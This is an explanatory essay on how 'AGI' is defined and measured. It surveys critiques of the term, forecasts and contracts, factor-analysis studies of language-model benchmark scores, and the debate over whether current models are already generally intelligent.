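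Mitchell's evidence shows how human intelligence works, but not that machines must work the same way. Her examples of chess and translation suggest that a machine can sometimes perform at a human level while working differently. Language models also learn from text written by millions of people, so they are less cut off from human culture than the solitary reward-maximiser she criticises. Still, anyone who expects progress on one ability to bring all the others needs evidence, which the term "general intelligence" doesn't provide.

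### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The bomb was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion left no doubt that it worked and its use had immediate effects. They expect neither to be true of AGI. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, some commentators called it AGI while others saw only marginal improvements. People disagreed similarly about GPT-6 Astra.

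Narayanan and Kapoor expect no immediate effects, for two reasons. First, they expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly as electricity and computers did, whatever a company announces. Those technologies took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganise around them. Second, they distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. For example, a program capable of running a bank has no power over the bank until the bank gives it access to the accounts.

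They conclude that an announcement of AGI has no implications for what businesses or governments should do. They argue that even OpenAI's charter definition describes the state of the world more than the system, because laws and institutions affect what work an AI can do. For example, no AI, however capable, could replace a medical researcher without permission to experiment on people.

This conclusion depends on change being slow and on people keeping control of the power they give AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might improve itself much faster than they expect, which could bring sudden changes. They want early warning of this, but point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from self-improvement, or the reverse. They also separate capability from power too sharply, since a system good at finding security flaws might gain access that nobody meant to give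 it.

A term can be useful even if it doesn't refer to a visible event. "Recession" is a useful term, for example, though economists usually identify the start of one months later. But if people can recognise AGI only afterwards, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, governments can't wait for it to arrive before deciding how to respond.

### The term's history and the problem of testing

In 2024, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the goal of AGI comes from seven movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their case that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, that the other movements are closely connected with it, and that wealthy supporters of these movements funded much of the work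 on AGI. Gebru and Torres also see the movements' interest in IQ as a legacy of eugenics.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that many debates in Silicon Valley rest on shared assumptions that outsiders may miss, but thinks Torres treats people who hold one TESCREAL belief as if they held them all. Many effective altruists, for instance, worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, it doesn't show that AGI is a bad concept. Correlation is still useful even though Francis Galton, who developed it, also founded eugenics. The history may explain why so many researchers treat building AGI as a goal that needs no defence, which also interests Gebru and Torres.

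Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of this history, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do anything, because nobody can say what it should and should not be used for. Engineers can test a bridge for a certain load, or scientists a drug for a certain disease, because they know the conditions in which people will use it. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with well-defined purposes.

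Developers could reply that they can test for particular dangers without listing every use. For example, they might check whether a model helps people make weapons, and then restrict who can use it. Such tests make the system safer in the respects tested, but they can't show that it is safe for uses nobody considered, so the objection still largely holds. However, it is an objection to a way of building systems, not to the term AGI, because a language model sold for every purpose would be just as hard to test if nobody called it AGI.

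### What a vague word can still do

Many useful words have unclear boundaries. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from other men, but people can still point to clear cases. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone driving there from far away doesn't need to know exactly where it begins until they arrive.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that the term used to work this way. In a 2026 essay, she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which gave a useful direction when every real system was far from all of them. But she thinks the best systems now meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so a general direction is no longer enough.

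Toner also explains why AI systems may meet different definitions of AGI years apart. Their abilities are uneven. If machines had progressed evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate and beyond, they might have met every definition at about the same time. A system can therefore clearly be AGI on one definition and clearly not on another, unlike a man with a little hair, who is a borderline case of baldness.

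Xu's contrast with narrow AI doesn't remove the difficulty. Toner argues that ChatGPT was already general in that sense in 2022, although it was below human level in most ways. If "general" only means "not narrow", the term no longer distinguishes today's leading systems from the ones people still hope for or fear. It remains a convenient name for the research tradition and the broad hope behind it, but it is not much use for describing how far a particular system has come.

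### Whether AGI is essentially contested

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept in 1956, with democracy and art among his examples. People have good reasons to go on disagreeing about such concepts, and more evidence or better definitions wouldn't settle the disagreement. Gallie required the concept to credit something with a valued achievement, one with several parts that people can weigh differently. Its standards must be open to change, and each side must know that others dispute its use. All sides must also trace their use back to a shared exemplar, and their competition must plausibly help to develop what they value in that exemplar.

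AGI meets some of these conditions. It has many parts, people weigh them differently, and everyone involved knows that the term is disputed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that AGI partially fits the conditions, but doesn't settle whether there is a shared exemplar. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that human intelligence is general, and Goertzel considers the human level an arbitrary point. It is also doubtful that "AGI" names a valued achievement, because some people use the term mainly as the name of a danger.

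To help tell whether a disagreement is only about a word, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that the two sides stop using the word and see whether they still disagree. Without the word "AGI", Huang may have no dispute with critics who agree with him about what AI agents can do. The disagreement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe would remain, because people would still want AI research to pursue different things. So the goals of AI research seem more essentially contested than the arrival of AGI. Much of the argument about arrival would end if people used a separate word for each definition.

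### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and how much time, memory and other resources the system may use. In this framework, one measure of a system's generality is its average performance across the tasks, with each task weighted by how often it comes up.

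Suppose a system must average at least 75 per cent across tasks to count as AGI, and it scores 90 per cent on office tasks and 20 per cent on household tasks. For an employer whose work is 90 per cent office tasks and 10 per cent household tasks, the weighted average is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83 per cent, so the system passes. For a family whose work is 30 per cent office tasks and 70 per cent household tasks, the average is 41 per cent, so it fails.

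Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can remove a system's AGI status. If a system succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks and the threshold is 95 per cent, moving 1 per cent of the probability from tasks it can do to tasks it can't makes it fail. But when scores run from 0 to 100 per cent, such a shift changes the average by at most one percentage point. If AGI status depends on this average, a small change can remove it only from a system close to the threshold.

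His last result is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. It resembles Rice's theorem, which is the same result for any non-trivial property of what programs do. Testers can still try one system on a large random sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds. Similarly, they can't decide for every possible program whether it plays legal chess, but they can learn a lot about one program by watching it play.

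Majumdar is right that the speaker must specify the tasks, and many disputes begin when people don't, but that doesn't make the term useless. "Tall" also depends on a comparison, since a tall child may be shorter than a short adult. People can usually infer that comparison from context, but with AGI they often can't. Hendrycks and colleagues do much of what Majumdar asks by defining AGI for a stated range of tasks.

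### Forecasts

The choice of definition has a large effect on when people expect AGI.

| Event | Who made the forecast | Median or even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
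| Machines can fully automate every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events that have written rules for deciding the outcome. Its question on weakly general AI requires one system to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Its question on the first general AI system has a harder Turing test and also requires the system to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. Somebody who expects rapid progress in software but slow progress in robotics could therefore consistently forecast an early date for the first question and a late date for the second.

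The researchers' dates come from a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites them as part of its evidence that the field lacks a settled target. The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do. The wording probably matters, since people who think about a whole job, such as a surgeon's, may notice difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. The survey is three years old, so the gap is more informative today than either date.

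### Contracts and law

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once made the definition of AGI worth a great deal of money. Under the early terms, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Elon Musk claimed in a 2024 lawsuit that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside the licence.

The two companies later tried to define the condition more precisely. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports from December 2024 that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Lawyers can check profits more easily than a level of intelligence, but profits don't measure intelligence. A narrow product could earn that much, and a highly intelligent system might not if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

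In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any developed after AGI, though some other terms still depended on the panel. By September 2026 Brockman was saying that the term no longer had a contractual role.

Lawmakers can also regulate broad systems without deciding what counts as AGI. The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition doesn't require the model to match humans, so it covers many models that few people would call AGI. The Act imposes extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Officials can check that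 number without agreeing on a theory of intelligence, but a developer may find a way to build an equally capable model with fewer calculations.

### The substitutes

Several terms now compete with AGI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI". He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can use a computer as a remote worker would and can work alone for days or weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this definition combines what the system can do with the access people give it.

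AI companies also set named thresholds for particular dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, reserves its "Critical" cybersecurity level for models that could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Three imaginary systems show how these terms differ.

| System | Transformative AI? | Powerful AI? | Over a danger threshold? |
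|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant in every field, but locked in a laboratory | No | Only in part | Probably |
| Designs cheap fusion reactors and does nothing else | Perhaps, after people build them | No | Probably not |
| Mediocre at most things, but an expert hacker | No | No | Yes |

"Transformative AI" suits someone who cares about the effects on society, but nobody can confirm that a system qualifies until those effects have appeared. Amodei's term describes the system itself, but would exclude a narrow invention that changed the world. The thresholds are the most useful for deciding what precautions to take, but they don't cover dangers that nobody has listed, and a system could cross one without being broadly capable.

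Toner recommends that anyone who predicts a sudden change name the ability they expect to cause it. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which might lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips. She suggests that people who only mean "much better than now" say exactly that. In the first post on her newsletter, she had preferred "human-level AI" to "AGI" because the vaguer-sounding term might prompt people to ask what the speaker means.

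Making a threshold precise does not settle who sets it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who checks the result and who may change the rule. These questions apply as much to the terms proposed to replace AGI as to AGI itself. OpenAI, for example, writes the thresholds in its own framework, decides whether its models have crossed them and can revise the document.

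## Whether the abilities of AI systems share a common factor

People who expect progress on one ability to bring progress on others often point to AI models' test scores. A single AI system has no g, but many of the thousands of language models that now exist have been tested on the same benchmarks. Researchers can treat the models as test-takers and the benchmarks as tests, and look for a common factor.

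Researchers look for a common factor using factor analysis or a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variance. That total includes variance unique to each test, which factor analysis separates out, so the percentages of variance explained by the two methods are not strictly comparable.

### Studies of language models

The first results seemed to conflict. In 2023 David Ilić found that a single factor explained 85 per cent of performance on two public leaderboards. Burnell, Hao and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is skill at predicting the next word. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with only 29 language models. The three factors correlated with one another, at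 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning. Analysing these correlations further, as Carroll did in his last step, might have produced a general factor.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied models trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The first component of the models' benchmark scores was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. Within a family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, each doubling of the computation used to train a model raised this component by about the same amount, though some families gained more per doubling than others.

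*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used tests chosen to represent four broad abilities from the CHC model. The four abilities did not appear as separate factors, and Ilić and Gignac settled on a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people.

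Most later studies have also found one dominant dimension, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The exception is *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), by Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, which reports eight separate skills.

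| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | Eight factors, chosen with a target of 85% |
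| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | Largest of five factors 72% of the shared variance |

The number of factors depends partly on the researchers' choices and the range of tests. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated, so no general factor could appear above the eight. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to test batteries that leave out relevant abilities, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble an adequate set for humans.

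### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale of general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes it as a combination of 39 benchmarks. Developers often test models released years apart on different benchmarks, because they stop using a benchmark once every new model does well on it. The index links these models through others that were tested on both the older and the newer benchmarks.

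Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which the index estimates from the results. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an index of 130 should score about 27 per cent and one with an index of 150 about 73 per cent. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index even if it is very capable in its field.

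The index may rank models correctly without measuring how much more capable one is than another. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be as large a gain as a rise from 140 to 150.

The benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, though some correlation is inevitable because the index is built from those benchmarks. In a principal component analysis of the underlying scores, the first component captured about half the variance. The researchers had filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which can make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

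A second, much smaller component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and completing long tasks but comparatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks without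 its models becoming exceptional at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if one kind of training improved everything. However, such data might itself produce broad gains.

### The effect of very different models

A strong common factor can come from analyzing very weak and very strong models together. The table below gives made-up scores for eight models on three tests.

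| Model | Coding | History | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large A | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Large B | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Large C | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Large D | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Small A | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Small B | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Small C | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Small D | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Among the four large models, all three correlations are exactly 0. A large model that is good at coding is no more likely than the other large models to be good at history. The same is true of the small models. But across all eight models, every correlation is 0.97, and the first component, which mostly reflects whether a model is large, captures 98 per cent of the variance.

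The same thing would happen if psychologists gave the same test to children aged from five to fifteen. Vocabulary would correlate with arithmetic, and even with shoe size, because all three increase with age. Intelligence tests avoid this by comparing children with others of the same age.

Kearns made a similar adjustment for the number of parameters, using scores on 19 sets of reasoning and language questions. The average correlation between sets was 0.64. Kearns fitted a curve that predicted each score from the model's size, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a measure of the first factor's strength fell by a fifth. So among models of the same size, those that do well on one set still tend to do well on others, but the tendency is weaker than the raw scores suggest.

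This adjustment does not hold compute constant. Training a model on ten times as much text as another of the same size takes about ten times as much compute, and some of the remaining correlation could come from such differences. Kearns's stronger conclusion, that the dominant factor was a proxy for size, is also doubtful. When Kearns added size to the statistical model and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100 per cent, the dominant factor split into two factors, which accounted for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But rescaling the scores without adding size produced almost the same split.

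Krakauer adjusted for release date instead, since newer models are usually better at everything. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stayed positive. Release date reflects compute only roughly, but it also reflects improvements in training methods, so this is further evidence that general progress over time doesn't fully explain the correlations.

Whether to make such adjustments depends on the question. If larger models become better at everything, removing the effect of size removes part of their general ability. Brain size correlates with g in people, and psychologists call g general without adjusting for it. Adjusted scores are better for predicting whether improving one ability in a model of a given size is likely to improve the rest.

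### Specialisation in newer models

Krakauer argues that the common factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the following months, and 64 per cent among four later ones. He accepts that four models are far too few to establish a trend. The later models also had more similar scores, which lowers correlations. When he instead added models to a single sample in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90 per cent.

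His other evidence is the correlations that remained after he removed the first component from five benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. The benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, so the negative average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. But competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions at 0.59, and school arithmetic with writing short programs at 0.53. This suggests two narrower groups of abilities below the general one, though 19 models are again a small sample.

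### Related models and similar tests

Models are also not independent cases. Anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and publish it under a new name, so a leaderboard may contain hundreds of descendants of one original. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates by comparing their scores, names and sizes. They obtained similar results with samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so the closest copies probably did not create the factor. But models with unrelated names can still share an ancestor, and nearly all models learned from overlapping collections of internet text. People's test scores are not completely independent either, since relatives share genes and schools, but researchers can choose a sample with few close relatives.

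The choice of tests can strengthen the factor too. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve measures came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and none required spatial ability. They concede that this may have inflated the factor, but point out that even the verbal tests in a standard human IQ battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Their tests were also longer than most human tests, which makes scores more reliable and correlations higher. Among the six shortest, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure.

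### Generality in a single system

Researchers can measure a system's breadth without comparing it with other systems. José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-Test, and his colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021. They ask whether a system's success depends only on how difficult a problem is, or also on what kind of problem it is.

Suppose 100 problems come in ten kinds, with one problem of each kind at each of ten levels of difficulty. One system solves the five easiest problems of every kind. Another solves all the problems of five kinds and none of the others. Both score 50 per cent, but the first system's success rate drops from 100 per cent to 0 after level 5, while the second's is 50 per cent at every level. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot success rate against difficulty. They measure capability by the area under the curve, which is the same for both systems, and generality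 by how sharply the curve falls, so the first system has the greatest possible generality and the second has the least.

Generality is then separate from capability, so a weak system can be very general. But the measure requires a single scale of difficulty for every kind of problem, so someone has to decide when a chess problem is as difficult as a translation. If difficulty means the proportion of people who fail, a system whose strengths differ from those of humans will look less general than it would on another scale.

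### Demand profiles

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 demands instead of a single scale of difficulty. Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Ten easy sums, for instance, involve more work than one and are harder to get entirely right, but they don't require better arithmetic.

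A language model assigns the ratings from written instructions, on scales that start at 0 and have no upper limit. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The model might rate this puzzle 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way and checked that the ratings agreed with human judgments.

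They then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted how each model's success fell as each demand rose. Each model's curves give it 18 ability scores, which don't depend on which other models were tested. If a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength in the third doesn't make up for that.

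Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length before answering did better at reasoning, learning and understanding other minds. Different kinds of development therefore seem to improve different abilities. They also found that many benchmarks require abilities other than those they are meant to measure. A mathematics test, for example, may also require general knowledge and careful reading. This overlap would make benchmark scores correlate even if the underlying abilities were independent, much as in Thomson's sampling model.

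The ratings also helped to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. These predictions were more accurate than those of programs that used only the question's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is good evidence that the scales capture something useful, though their categories come largely from research on people and may miss abilities that only machines have.

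### Predicting untested abilities

A common factor can help predict results on a test that a model hasn't taken. Kearns left out each of the 19 sets of questions in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used these estimates to predict the highest fifth of scores on the missing set. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's method and 1.47 with principal components, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predictions based only on the number of parameters had an error of 3.56. Scores on the other sets were therefore much better predictors than size alone, although all 19 sets came from the same benchmark.

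Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would perform as an agent. Their prediction was accurate, even though they had developed it using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability was especially important in this prediction, so one general score would have left out useful information.

These predictions work best for models and tests like those already in the data. They could fail if a developer trained a model heavily for the known benchmarks and neglected everything else. A common factor also gives no information about an ability that every model in the sample lacks. If all of them scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, a model's high general score would not be a reason to expect it to remember yesterday's conversation.

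A strong common factor does not show that any model has reached a particular level of ability. Ilić and Gignac cite a proposal by Gignac and a colleague to define AGI by the positive correlations between abilities, whatever the level of performance. By that definition, a population of models that all performed far below people could count as having AGI, while a single system that surpassed people at everything would not qualify on its own. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call the factor they found "artificial general ability", partly because the models may be showing what they have learned rather than intelligence.

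Training that improves one ability might also weaken another. In Burnell and colleagues' data from 2023, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on predicting ordinary text. The models differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the training caused both differences.

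## Whether current AI systems are already general

A common factor across thousands of models does not settle whether any one of them is general. Well before anyone made such claims about GPT-6 Astra, some researchers argued directly that the best language models were general.

### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), compared ChatGPT and its rivals to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for new purposes. Similarly, a language model can attempt a new task when someone describes it, while a narrow AI system performs only the tasks its engineers had in mind. One of their examples is asking for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give"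 and "take".

They also claimed that these models were competent at almost any task that people can do with information, as long as someone can put it into words and score the result. This claim was too strong, since Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models below Competent on most tasks.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument. It informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires both breadth across fields and strong performance within them, as Erika Johnson explained for the University of California. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability.

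Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasoning competently about creative and practical matters. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that the best models meet the first two. In a Turing test in March 2025, for example, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human. They don't require machines to reach the third tier, because few humans do.

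The argument depends on judging people and machines by the same evidence. We credit a colleague with general intelligence because of what she says and does, without looking inside her head. If a model's behaviour is at least as impressive, Chen and colleagues see no fair reason to deny it general intelligence. They conclude that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual people do. They set aside the view that even humans lack it, which they consider coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI. LeCun, who holds that view, could accept their comparison and conclude that neither people nor models have it.

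*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the essay, objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many readers take AGI to mean a system that can do most jobs, which is more than the essay argues for.

### Whether the same behaviour is the same evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the comparison in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown, but a glance is no longer enough if she knows that many people have been making imitation fruit. Maudlin argues that it is similarly reasonable to consider that engineers built a machine to produce humanlike answers. He adds that an enormous table of stored replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent.

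The fruit example shows that a good answer can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. The stored table is less of a problem in practice, because it might have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this and says his point is conceptual. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call his point a "prescriptive" criticism, one that requires a system to work in a particular way as well as pass the test. They think if passing a test isn't enough, someone should improve the test.

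Tests can also overstate or understate ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. It also describes the opposite error, in which a test taker fails only because the procedure is unfamiliar or the material is hard to perceive.

Chen and colleagues also reject the objection that intelligence requires a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that this reply fits badly with their own definition of general intelligence. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, the alien might be intelligent without having general intelligence.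 They could answer that their definition requires only "almost all" of these tasks, but they would then have to explain how many can be missing.

Critics also object that language models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one. The two do play chess equally well, but most people would expect the one who learned chess faster to learn Go faster too. The reply therefore won't persuade Chollet or Bach, who measure intelligence by learning.

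### The case that it has not

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), argue that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with flexible competence. A model trained on questions much like those in a test may do badly when conditions change slightly. In medical studies they cite, models kept answering correctly even when key information was missing, which suggests the models were relying on something other than that information. Small changes to the questions also made their answers unstable.

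They also compare how people and models judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the input. This difference is relevant to Chen and colleagues' reply that hallucination (presenting false information as fact) doesn't rule out general intelligence, since people have false memories and biases too. Someone who knows the limits of her knowledge is easier to rely on than someone who makes as many mistakes without warning.

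Models now hallucinate less, though how much less depends on the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives hallucination rates of 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2 per cent for Astra in OpenAI's own tests. In tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, the rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which could keep the effect that small even if the systems were highly capable.

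They also argue that AGI originally meant robust competence under new conditions, and that other people have since weakened the definition. Gary Marcus, one of the three, had said much the same about Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, he judged language models by criteria he had drawn up after consulting Goertzel and Legg, and found that the models hardly met them. The history supports him only in part. Early AGI researchers did want flexible learners, but they used "general" to mean "not narrow", and language models are clearly general in that sense.

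Goertzel has used Astra. He told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do on his own, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He did not say that it can do everything he can, which would meet almost any human standard.

### The ten tasks

According to Business Standard, OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI. After Brockman and Huang made that claim, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. The available evidence on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from how they built it, came from earlier GPT models. Astra had not been directly tested on other proposed parts of general intelligence.

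The comparison included ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, sets out the terms. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if they can't. A panel of judges will decide. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

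Three of the ten tasks require prize-level work, so an AI system must do such work in at least one field to reach eight. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post objected that this is more than AGI requires. The consultancy Forrester makes a similar complaint in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), whose title gives the firm's own verdict. According to *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote at Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Days later he said that Astra met one or two, as Business Today reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Even if Astra met seven, Marcus would win the bet, while Chen and colleagues would have more evidence than they think necessary.

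### What each side requires

The two sides are arguing about breadth, transfer, autonomy and open-endedness. A system shows transfer when learning one task improves its performance on another. Autonomy is the ability to work without human direction, and open-endedness is the ability to keep learning and producing new things.

| | Breadth | Transfer | Autonomy | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
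| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | Yes, to tasks nobody trained the system for | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, with strong performance | Yes, as flexible competence | No | No |
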